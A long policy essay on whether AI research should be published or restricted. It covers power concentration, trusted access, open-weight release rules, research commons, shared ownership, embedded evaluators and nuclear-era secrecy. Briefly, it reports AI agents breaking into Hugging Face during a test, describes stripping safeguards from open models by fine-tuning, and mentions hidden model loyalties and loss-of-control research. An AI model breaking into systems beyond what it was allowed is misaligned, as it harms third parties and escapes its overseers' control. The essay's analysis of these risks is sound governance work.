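Baumol's theory requires newcomers to have the same technology as the incumbent. In AI, newcomers have often got that technology from published research. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argued in a 2024 essay that open methods had already produced credible alternatives to the large companies' systems. Over 1,000 researchers collaborated on BLOOM, a fully open language model that is comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 and works in 46 languages. Another open project, Polyglot-Ko, was then the best Korean language model. Chatham House concedes that creating a new model is prohibitively expensive, but expects smaller companies to enter by adapting existing ones, which costs much less.

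Konwinski cites the internet as a precedent. Telecommunications and computing companies had strong incentives to build closed networks, but Vint Cerf helped develop protocols that let any network connect to any other, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it. Entrepreneurs could then start companies without a network owner's permission. Konwinski fears that AI will instead become a "permissioned frontier" that scientists can reach only by joining one of a few secretive laboratories.

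New competitors also limit an established company's power only if its customers can leave. Naam thinks they can, because language models lack the network effects that tied people to particular operating systems, and the barriers to switching can stay near zero. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) is less optimistic, because a user who has spent months correcting one company's system and teaching it about their work cannot take that history to a competitor. Publishing the training method would not help this user, but requiring companies to hand over the history might.

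### Decisions that affect everyone need public knowledge

A restriction can be correct and still lack legitimacy. The laboratory with the cheap training method may be right that publishing it would be dangerous, but nobody outside it can remove the people who decided, so Pettit's objection to unchecked power still applies. Outsiders also can't contest the decision unless they know about it and the reasons for it.

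The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay extends this to the whole industry. It describes firms that train a model, own the machines it runs on and change the rules about who may use it whenever they choose. The essay treats these as constitutional decisions, which the firms make in private. Konwinski draws the same lesson from Anthropic's reversed policy. He thinks the company's bad choice mattered less than its assumption that it was entitled to make it. He argues that "good intentions are not a governance system", though he grants that many leaders of the large laboratories are thoughtful people.

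Democracies accept some secrecy. Legislators on intelligence committees read documents that voters never see, and judges sometimes hear classified evidence. Their authority comes from public law, and voters can replace the legislators. A private laboratory has no such authority, so the argument for openness is harder for a company to answer than for a government with working oversight.

This check on power also requires less than full publication. To challenge a restriction, people need to know what kind of work it covers, who decided on it, on what evidence, and what has happened since. They seldom need the technical details required to reproduce the work, though Szilard's dilemma remains when it is dangerous to reveal even the reason for a restriction.

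### Naam's test for changing his mind

Naam sets out the broader choice in the essay *two ai futures to choose from*. In the "Singleton" future, the most trustworthy people build a single extremely powerful AI, and everyone's safety depends on how well they designed it. In the "Plural" future, almost everyone has access to powerful AI, and many systems and their users check one another. He prefers the second because plural societies have proved more resilient and have done more for people's freedom. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up on family stories about a government that lied to its citizens.

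Even in a plural world, he expects accidents, malicious use and unintended effects, as with the printing press and the internet. In the interview, he says that several competing closed laboratories are already much less risky than one, and that open weights add further protection. He does not insist that every laboratory publish everything.

Naam puts the burden of proof on people who want a singleton and asks them for extremely strong evidence instead of hypotheticals. He contrasts their thought experiments about runaway AI with a century of catastrophes caused by concentrated power. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because history shows what dictators do with armies and police, but the claim that secret AI research would create a new dictator is as much a forecast as the claim that AI would run out of control. Most supporters of vetting don't want a singleton either, and they can favour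 having many laboratories while still wanting someone to check a paper on pathogens.

Asked what evidence would change his preference, Naam said he would have to believe that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". His condition is clear, but it is a belief, and he doesn't say what evidence would lead him to it. For example, he doesn't say whether an AI escaping its developer's control would count, or trying to escape in a laboratory test. The words "by itself" also exclude people using AI to kill, so a published method that helped terrorists cause a pandemic could be an enormous disaster without meeting his condition.

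A reader commenting on the essay objects that countries and organisations will build models for their own purposes, and that diversity is not automatically good. The reader gives the example of a world with many kinds of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Naam's case also depends on the many systems restraining one another, which having many of them does not guarantee.

### LeCun's doubts about the danger

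Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a conference in Geneva in July 2025 that restricting research to hold back rivals would backfire. Observer's *Meta’s Yann LeCun Defends Open-Source A.I. Amid Geopolitical Tension* (2025) quotes him: "They'll still get access—just with a delay." Meanwhile, the restricting country would lose what it learns from everyone else. LeCun's main fear was that AI would come to mediate every digital interaction. He wanted people to be able to choose among open systems with different biases, as they can among newspapers.

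For a supporter of vetting, a delay may be enough. If defenders can repair their systems in the extra year, the restriction has worked even though the rival catches up. LeCun can dismiss the delay because he doubts that the technology is very dangerous. Xataka reports that at the VivaTech conference in June 2026, he described today's AI as a way to spread existing human knowledge that does not yet generate anything new. He called it medieval obscurantism to block such a tool as too dangerous. But existing knowledge does not include software flaws that nobody has noticed, and Xataka also reports that companies used Mythos to find vulnerabilities. The more often models make such discoveries, the less LeCun's comparison with a library supports publishing whatever they can do.

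In November 2026 LeCun accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers so that governments would outlaw open models and leave him in control. He compared this to an Ottoman ban on printing in Arabic. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) notes that the history is more complicated: printers in Aleppo were producing Arabic books by 1706, the sultan authorised a press in the capital in 1727, and historians have questioned some accounts of earlier bans. Amodei had said in July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and had called those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

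LeCun has commercial interests of his own. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that after leaving Meta he founded AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models and raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. He gains if investors conclude that the large laboratories are on the wrong path. We can't tell from either man's interests whether a particular method is dangerous, which is a good reason to have someone independent examine it.

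### Everything open, or only the foundations

People who defend "openness" want different things. LeCun wants open research and open models, and rejects danger as a reason to block today's systems. Chatham House praises projects such as BLOOM that publish their code and training data as well as the model, but accepts proportionate regulation.

Large companies often ask only for open weights, but a company can release a model's weights and still keep secret how it made them. On 24 July 2026 a coalition of 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, called for wider use of models that institutions can download and modify. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run such models. More than 270 had signed the call by 3 August, according to Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg,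 argued that month in the *Wall Street Journal* that extreme concentration of power in the name of safety seemed dangerous, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Concentrating AI Power in a Few Companies Is 'Dangerous'*.

A third group wants general ideas, methods and tools to be open but would let developers restrict particular models with dangerous capabilities. Konwinski comes closest to this view. He rejects "openness at all costs", takes cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, and proposes a research commons in which independent scientists would share computing power and access to leading models. He doesn't explain what the commons should do if a member discovers something too dangerous to share.

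Opening only the foundations is probably a moderate compromise for most research. Examiners can measure a model's skill at hacking, and the developer can withhold that model while the science behind it stays public. The compromise fails for work like the cheap training method, which is itself a foundation. Publishing it could help thousands of people build the kind of model the developer is withholding. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict general training methods and leave most applications alone, nearly the reverse of what Konwinski wants.

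### Whether publication disperses power

Publishing AI research may not disperse power even if secrecy concentrates it, though advocates of openness often infer one from the other. A powerful AI developer needs more than a method. Konwinski himself puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars, and says that universities can hardly get access to systems built on their own research.

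Suppose a leading company has 100,000 chips and a university group has 1,000, and that a new method makes each chip ten times as productive. The effect of publishing the method depends on who discovered it:

| Who discovers the method | Company's advantage if the method stays secret | Company's advantage if the discoverer publishes |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 1,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| The university | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 |

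The company's advantage shrinks tenfold if it publishes, but grows tenfold if the university does, because the company can apply the university's method to far more chips. Leading laboratories now withhold much of their own work but can read what others publish, so open science can strengthen them. Konwinski acknowledges this problem, writing that academic contributions should not exist solely to improve private companies' products.

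Publication helps most when people need to reach a certain level of ability, and least when they must keep up with a richer opponent. If 1,000 chips and the new method are enough to build a system that finds the flaws in a hospital's software, the hospital benefits however many chips the company has. But competing for customers often requires keeping up with a richer opponent, and resisting a coup might too.

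It also matters who receives the power. Publication can spread a method from one company to twenty governments without giving citizens more control over any of them. A government that could not have developed a surveillance system might build one from public research and use it on people who have no army or police of their own. Publishing papers also does not create a framework that can coordinate the parties, set boundaries and step in when something goes wrong. Decentralisation works only within such a framework, according to Alex Chalmers, whose argument Belshaw summarises in *The concentration of power in AI labs*.

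Open research also would not stop most of the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe. A rival who knows the leader's methods and has enough chips may be able to reduce the leader's exclusive access. But the public cannot learn from a paper whether the robots in a particular army will obey an unlawful order. Even published weights offer limited protection against a secret loyalty, since the conspirators could release a clean model and install a different one in the ministries. Somebody independent would have to inspect the system actually in use and have the authority to switch it off.

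## Proposals that keep AI power contestable while vetting dangerous capability

Several proposals try to avoid a choice between secrecy and unrestricted publication. In most of them, scientists publish the general foundations of AI, a vetting body restricts a narrow set of dangerous capabilities, and outsiders can hold that body to account. For instance, a new way to test models for bias would be public, but a model that can break into a hospital's network on its own would not. If the vetting body refused a researcher access to that model, it would have to give a reason, and someone else could overrule it.

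In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, the computer scientists Asawa and Gonzalez argue for such a middle course, and they regard both the fear of misuse and the fear of a few dominant companies as legitimate. They point to patents, which give inventors temporary protection in return for publicly explaining their inventions, and to medicine, where companies develop drugs but regulators and outside researchers help validate them. They offer these as precedents for creating a new system rather than as models to copy. Patents in particular would not solve the problem, because they let anyone read how an invention works, and with dangerous research that disclosure causes the harm.

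Some proposals base access on how dangerous a model is, so that anyone can use a harmless model but only vetted people can use a dangerous one. Others give more people a role in owning, running or inspecting the leading projects. Nearly all give more detail about the restrictions than about how anyone could challenge them.

### Structured access and trusted access

Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, described structured access in a 2022 paper of that name. The developer keeps a model on its own servers and answers users' requests over the internet. Shevlane pointed out that a model is also a tool that people can use without having a copy, whereas debates about publishing AI had mostly treated it as information to release or withhold. The developer has to limit what users can do with the model and stop them from removing those limits by altering or reverse-engineering it, so Shevlane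 preferred cloud services to software that runs on the user's own machine.

Trusted access adds vetting of users for the most dangerous functions. Suppose a developer tests a new model, finds that it can break into hospital networks, and trains the public version to refuse such requests. A security firm that protects hospitals then applies for a version that refuses less. The developer checks who the firm is, which systems it defends and how it will secure its account. If the firm is approved, the developer logs its requests and can close the account for probing networks that don't belong to the firm's clients. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, broadly follows this pattern. Some biologists want similar managed access to sensitive results in their field.

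The developer decides when the restriction ends. The basic design does not require it to reconsider, even if competitors now offer the same capability or software companies have fixed the flaws the model can find. The developer also classifies the model, decides who can use it and keeps the logs. A rejected firm can reapply, but the same people will review its application.

Asawa and Gonzalez object to this arrangement for scientists, arguing that outside access can't be fully impartial while laboratories decide which researchers get it, what they may study and when it ends. They want governance standards for these decisions, and secure ways for trusted researchers to examine a model's internal workings, which ordinary paid access does not allow.

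A generous programme can have the same weakness. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how*, reports that OpenAI is giving 100,000 researchers free access to its frontier models through 2027. That is many more people than a scheme for vetted defenders would normally admit. But a scientist who plans a five-year project around the offer depends on OpenAI to renew it.

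Governments can end access too. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, describe how the US restriction on foreign users of Fable 5 cut off Americans as well. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce told Anthropic to obtain licences before giving foreigners its two most advanced models, including Fable 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models worldwide. Companies and officials in allied countries got no notice, and their contracts gave them no remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that countries negotiate guarantees of access in advance. To be useful, such a guarantee would need to specify the grounds for withdrawal, a notice period and an arbitrator whom neither side controls.

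### Rules for releasing open weights

Structured access works only while the developer keeps the model's weights private. A developer that plans to publish them has to settle every question of danger before release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) set out a procedure for doing so in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. Their framework applies only to open-weight models near the frontier, so it does not cover a student who publishes a small model.

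The developer first attacks its own model by fine-tuning it on harmful material and editing the weights directly, then measures what the altered version can do. Tse and colleagues want to know the most harm the model could do in the wrong hands, and ordinary tests, which only send the model questions, show only the minimum. The developer then compares the result with what people can already do using existing tools and models, which gives the marginal risk of the release.

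Tse and colleagues recommend judging a model overall, based on where people will run it, who might misuse it, the worst it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. They distinguish four groups of users. Ordinary users rely on bypass tricks that others have published. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, professional teams can retrain it fully, and well-resourced actors have expertise and computing power comparable to the model developer's. Publishing a model makes it available to all four groups at once. A professional team can also remove the safeguards and republish the model, and ordinary users can then download the dangerous version without any skill. The framework therefore sets a lower danger threshold for an open model than for a closed model with the same abilities.

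The developer then puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Green | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for problems through whatever feedback it receives |
| Yellow | Releases the model in stages, admits vetted researchers and auditors, limits access to particular uses, or offers an API while it considers releasing the weights |
| Red | Suspends the release and evaluates the model again |

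Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026, citing dual-use risks. Vetted security partners first examined the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and it published the full weights after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

A developer can log what users do during the early stages, but not after publication. As partial substitutes, Tse and colleagues suggest that the developer study misuse of similar closed services, search public websites for altered copies, and embed identifying marks in the weights, though a determined user can remove the marks. They also expect hosting platforms to take over some identity checks and monitoring, which would make another private company a gatekeeper.

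Restrictions under the framework have no fixed term. A capability that is too dangerous today may become acceptable once defences improve, so a developer can relax its threshold over time, but it cannot reimpose a restriction that it relaxed too early. Tse and colleagues also want developers to retest a model after any significant change, and to check periodically whether small, individually acceptable increases in risk have added up to a large one.

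Özcan and colleagues also favour tiers. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, suggests that developers might one day offer some weights only to verified users. Such a scheme would be fragile, since a single verified user could make the weights open to everyone by uploading them to a public site.

The framework's main weakness is that developers classify their own models. Z.AI helped write the rules and benefits when people adopt its models. Tse and colleagues want outside audits, especially for open models that exceed the best closed ones. But they provide no appeal for a researcher whom a developer excludes from a yellow-zone model, or for a critic who thinks a green-zone model belongs in the red zone. They also don't settle who is responsible when someone alters a published model and does harm with it.

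### Konwinski's research commons

Sorting access by danger doesn't change who controls frontier AI. Konwinski's research commons would give independent scientists their own frontier institution, with shared computing, models, staff and operational support. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He admits that even a well-funded commons won't match the budgets of the largest laboratories, but he hopes that having fewer resources will push its members towards new designs, safety techniques and evaluations that richer laboratories overlook.

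The funding so far is small by industry standards. Konwinski has put $100 million of his own money into the Laude Institute, a non-profit that funds computer science research, according to Semafor. Its first major grant gives $3 million a year for five years to a new AI systems laboratory at Berkeley, due to open in 2027, AiNews reports. If one frontier training effort costs $1 billion, the low end of Konwinski's estimate, the entire grant would pay for 1.5 per cent of it. Gonzalez is among the researchers at the new laboratory, so he has a personal interest in the case for funding independent institutions.

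National Compute, a new company, could be another source of shared computing. It is pooling capacity from several cloud providers and will charge researchers, companies and government agencies for what they use. Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, which relays a Politico report, describes the company's plan to donate $100 million of computing credits to the US government's Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI to speed up science. The company aims for 2 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and has 750 megawatts allocated so far. The scheme would help researchers who cannot get computing at all. But venture capital funds and institutional investors finance the company, and officials would presumably choose which scientists receive the donated credits, so the scheme is closer to a subsidised marketplace than to a commons.

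Asawa and Gonzalez say that such a public-interest institution should train researchers and policymakers, study both capabilities and safety, and advise governments. They argue that officials who want to regulate a laboratory now depend on that laboratory for expertise. Existing evaluators help but mostly react to what the companies build, whereas the institution would do frontier research itself.

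They recognise that some frontier laboratories started with similar aims and changed when they needed more money than donors would give. They propose permanent funding from governments, industry and philanthropists. This would make it harder for one angry donor to close the institution, but the companies that helped pay for it could still influence what it studied. Neither essay specifies who would admit members or who would hear a complaint from a scientist the commons rejected.

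### Open Global Investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes spreading ownership of the companies that develop AGI. One or more companwould develop it under government regulation, and people and governments around the world would buy shares in them. The proposal resembles the present system, and he presents it as an improvement on that system and an alternative to nationalisation.

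His main illustration is an American company called AGI Corp. Anyone could buy its shares, including governments the United States considers rivals, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent per country. The US government could still stop the company from selling an unsafe product, halt its work on more advanced models until it met safety standards, and insist on vetting its technical staff to prevent espionage. In return, the government would promise not to seize the company or force foreign shareholders out.

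Bostrom wants to make that promise harder to break. Treaties could protect investors, and the company could put some data centres abroad. Its American data centres could be built to run only while enough foreign governments kept sending cryptographic approvals. No single country could stop the machines, but two-thirds of the countries together could. Politicians and wealthy people who owned shares would also have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. Bostrom argues that property law is older and better tested than any institution governments might invent for AGI.

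Bostrom also claims that the model is fairer than a nationalised American project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same share) to 1 (one person has everything). Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a project that they alone owned in equal parts would score about 0.96. He estimates that worldwide share ownership scores between 0.90 and 0.92. Both distributions are extremely unequal, as he acknowledges, and people in poor countries would have very little influence.

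The comparison also fits profit better than control. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote, others ten and others a thousand. If founders owned 1 per cent of all shares, each with a thousand votes, and the public owned the rest with one vote each, the founders would have about 91 per cent of the votes. Millions of people could profit from AGI Corp without being able to change any of its decisions. Bostrom would like votes as well as profits to be widely distributed, but a stock market does not ensure this.

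Open investment doesn't require open research, so AGI Corp could publish nothing about its training methods. Its shareholders might prefer that, because secrecy protects their profits. A stock market listing does require some disclosure, and Bostrom mentions the risk of revealing sensitive information to competitors as one reason several leading developers have stayed private. But shareholders can't check whether a model is safe by reading the accounts or voting for directors. If AGI Corp had a legal duty to serve the public and neglected it, a foreign government could sue, but an ordinary scientist whom the company refused access would have little recourse.

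Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one such company or several. If there were only one, the government might suppress the company's competitors, and the company would have more time to make its systems safe. But it would have no rivals, so only the government, the courts and the voting shareholders could restrain it.

### A joint project between allies

Countries could also build frontier AI together. Supporters often compare this to CERN, the European physics laboratory where many countries jointly run the Large Hadron Collider. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that countries without a frontier developer pool their capability regionally as one part of their strategy. They estimate that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, and that the cost of staying at the leading edge grows two to three and a half times each year,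 which few countries could afford alone.

A joint laboratory could publish its basic science, share dangerous models among its member governments and let each of them inspect the work. If one member wanted to use a model against its own citizens, the others could notice and object. But the laboratory would give citizens no right of appeal unless its founding treaty created one, and people in excluded countries would depend on the members just as they now depend on companies.

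Bostrom compares the CERN model with his own mainly on security. Physicists can share results with colleagues anywhere, but an AGI project would have to protect its code and models from spies while employing staff from many countries, some perhaps with diplomatic protection. Limiting membership to allies would reduce the problem but not remove it. He also expects governments to be slow to agree on a project and to struggle to match a company's speed. And a joint project wouldn't stop companies or excluded countries from competing with it.

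Intelsat, a treaty organisation that built a global satellite network, offers a more commercial precedent. Member countries owned shares and had votes roughly in proportion to how much they invested and used the network. A second chamber gave every country one vote, and some decisions needed a large majority. The United States dominated at first, but other members gained power over time. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries built a competing network called Intersputnik. Under rules like Intelsat's, a country that supplies most of an AI project's money and chips might accept limits on its control. The rules would not help a researcher from a member country if the project wrongly refused them, because only governments had votes.

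### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work inside a laboratory and can see much of what its employees see. Unlike a commons or a joint project, they don't need a frontier model of their own, so companies can start admitting them now.

Laboratories already let outsiders test their models. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and the tests of GPT-5 covered skills such as deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory experiments. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model isn't enough. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The problem arose early in development,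 so a check just before release couldn't have caught it. Risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, and an outsider who can only send questions to a model learns little about either. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it evaluates models and wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the Hugging Face incident supports its argument.

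In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Unlike the public, an evaluator who sees the evidence could therefore judge whether a particular secret protects people or only the company's profits.

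Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a procedure in which the developer makes specific claims about safety, evaluators try to prove or disprove them, and the public reads the result. For example, if a company claimed to monitor every internal session in which an AI agent ran code, an evaluator could examine 1,000 sessions. Finding 40 unmonitored sessions would disprove the claim, and the evaluator could publish that finding without revealing how to train a model. Apollo Research warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

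Money is an obvious way to capture an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work directly. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. Even if Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, it has a reason to keep a business partner happy. Anthropic was also discussing pilot projects with non-profits, which would use their own funds.

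Evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. An evaluator working inside the company may learn much less if employees avoid it.

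On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. No law required OpenAI to do more. The leading companies promised at the White House in September to work with outside auditors, but that promise is voluntary.

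Even a free and honest evaluator may miss a danger, so a clean report may not mean that a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results often reveal little about a model's behaviour outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, finds that the problem is worse when many agents act together.

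### The designs side by side

Few of these proposals plan for a captured vetter, so the last column of the table is a judgement about the likely result.

| Proposal | What becomes open | Who faces vetting | Who vets | How to appeal a refusal | If someone captures the vetter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured and trusted access | Use of a model on set terms | Users who want dangerous functions | The developer | Ask the developer again | Critics and competitors lose access |
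| Open-weight framework | Weights of models that seem safe enough | Early testers and approved users | The developer, sometimes with auditors | No set route | A dangerous model gets out for good, or a safe one stays closed |
| Research commons | Computing, models and most findings | Members | Unsettled | Unsettled | Funders steer the research, though members may be able to leave and criticise them |
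| Open Global Investment | Shares and some votes | Technical staff, and buyers of high-vote shares | The company and its host government | Courts, shareholder votes and elections | Small shareholders keep their profits but lose any influence |
| Joint allied project | Work shared among members | Staff and countries that want to join | Member governments | Through the applicant's own government | Other members can object, but outsiders can't |
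| Embedded evaluators | Evidence and conclusions about safety | The evaluators | The laboratory | Tell the public, if the contract allows it | The public trusts a false assurance |

Laboratories choose their own embedded evaluators, the people who will judge them. Having an outside body appoint the evaluators would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. Evaluators could then also hear appeals under the other proposals, for example from a security firm that a developer had refused trusted access. They would need the authority to overrule the developer, which no company has offered them.

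### Where foundations and dangers overlap

All of these designs are easier to run when a developer can remove the dangerous part of its work and publish the rest, which may be possible for some subjects. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which developers filtered hazardous text out of the training data. The resulting models strongly resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material and performed as well as before on unrelated tasks. But a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt. Removing knowledge after training is much less reliable, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods. Some researchers have tried to confine chosen capabilities to separate modules that a developer could withhold, though only in small models.

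*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from the American AI company Thinking Machines, treats whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence as a research question. The answer probably depends on the subject. Few people need a model that knows how to make a pathogen more lethal, so most users lose nothing when that knowledge is filtered out. Hacking is harder to remove, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first.

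A general training method is harder still to vet, since it may have no dangerous content. Suppose that training a model that can break into well-defended networks takes 20,000 chips three months, and that a laboratory discovers how to do it with half the computing. Eight organisations each own 20,000 suitable chips, and another twelve each own 10,000. If the laboratory publishes its method, those twelve can train the model in three months instead of six. They might include a university consortium that wants to protect hospitals and the intelligence agency of a hostile state. The laboratory can't publish only the parts that help the consortium, because the agency would use the same parts.

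#### The method under the open-weight framework

The laboratory trains a model with the new method, attacks its own safeguards and finds that the model can break into hospital networks. It therefore places the model in the yellow zone, lets vetted security firms use it and keeps the weights private, which is how the framework is meant to handle such a model.

The framework of Tse and colleagues does not cover the paper, because it governs the release of weights, not training methods. The laboratory could follow every rule for its model and publish the method on the same day, and within three months any of the twelve organisations could have a similar model. To close this gap, the laboratory could extend its worst-case analysis to papers and ask what a well-resourced reader could build. It would need to know who owns enough chips, which governments may know better than any company. Because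 the method halves its training costs, the laboratory would also have a strong commercial reason to call the method too dangerous to publish.

A time limit would reduce the temptation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, other improvements would halve the requirement in about seven and a half months even if the laboratory kept its method secret. The restriction could lapse after eight months unless an independent panel renewed it. The method would still be valuable then, because it would halve the computing still needed. But the twelve organisations could already train the original model in three months without it, so the laboratory would have to give the panel a new reason for keeping the secret.

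#### The method in a research commons

Now suppose a scientist in a research commons makes the discovery. Asawa and Gonzalez write that open science doesn't always have to release model weights, or even the main secrets that give one laboratory an advantage over another. The commons could therefore keep the method on its shared computers. Members would check whether the saving was real and whether the method made models less safe. They could use it to train a defensive model for hospitals at half the cost. A panel that included people from outside the commons could decide when to publish. Far more scientists would have examined the method than if one company had kept it.

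The wider membership also makes the secret harder to keep. If 500 members know the method and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 39 per cent. If only 50 people in a company know it, the chance is about 5 per cent. The commons could restrict the method to a small vetted group, but most of its members would be in the same position as people outside a closed laboratory. Its scientists might also object to hiding their best result from colleagues at other universities, and some would leave.

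#### What the other proposals would do

Under Open Global Investment, the host government could vet the staff who knew the method and block the sale of a dangerous model built with it. The company would decide whether to publish the method, and most shareholders would gain if it did not. A joint allied project would share the method among its members' governments. This would prevent a single company from monopolising it, but would let every member build the dangerous model more cheaply.

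Embedded evaluators couldn't separate the method's uses either, but they could test the laboratory's reasons for secrecy. They could measure the saving, ask the government how many organisations have enough chips, and read managers' internal messages about publication. If the managers wrote only about competitors and never mentioned hospitals, the evaluators could report that without describing the method. The laboratory would then have to defend its real motive in public, although it could still refuse to publish.

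## What secrecy and clearances did in nuclear research

In 1939, nuclear physicists realised that splitting uranium atoms might make a bomb possible, and they had to choose whether to publish their research or withhold it. Over the next forty years, scientists and officials tried voluntary silence, review by colleagues, secrecy laws and security clearances. Several proposals for AI rely on the same measures, and the nuclear record is long enough for us to compare what people expected from them with what happened.

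### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

Leo Szilard argued for secrecy before anyone knew that uranium could split. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that in 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. They also considered secrecy alien to science.

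In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that uranium fission had been discovered. A neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, could split a uranium atom. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might follow. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought this unlikely and answered Szilard's request for secrecy with "Nuts!" Both men believed they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an improbable danger and Szilard by assuming the danger was real and preparing for it.

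On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, warning of bombs that would be especially dangerous "in the hands of certain governments". He promised to cable if American physicists agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, describing his own work on uranium without mentioning secrecy. No cable arrived for weeks, and in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

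The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing. On 15 March, as they finished writing up their results, German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded Fermi to delay the papers. Fermi still thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go along with the majority.

Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French group on 31 March with a plan. Authors would still submit papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers, joined the plan. Niels Bohr agreed to it, although he doubted that anyone could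 keep important results from military experts.

Joliot replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, and he announced in a second cable that he would publish. Weart gives several reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. If his group stayed silent while others published, it might lose both credit and the money it needed to develop nuclear power. An American news service had already reported, wrongly, that a laboratory in Washington had made the French discovery first. Joliot's group also doubted that everyone would honour a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Later in April Joliot told Szilard that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question.

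On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. A British physicist warned his government, and German scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Both countries then started official research programmes. Weart concludes that Szilard's effort failed disastrously after coming very close to success.

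That may overstate how much a successful pact would have hidden. According to *Nuclear Fission (1986)*, a study of public and scientific reactions in 1939, it was common knowledge that an atomic bomb had come closer. German scientists already knew about fission and could have measured the neutrons themselves. Delaying publication might have slowed their government's response by some months, but it would not have hidden the idea of a bomb.

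### Breit's review of manuscripts

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. The United States was neutral, and its journals kept publishing fission research. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to organise secrecy. He suggested paying young physicists extra for withholding papers, since they needed publications to establish themselves. The committee did almost nothing, and in April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

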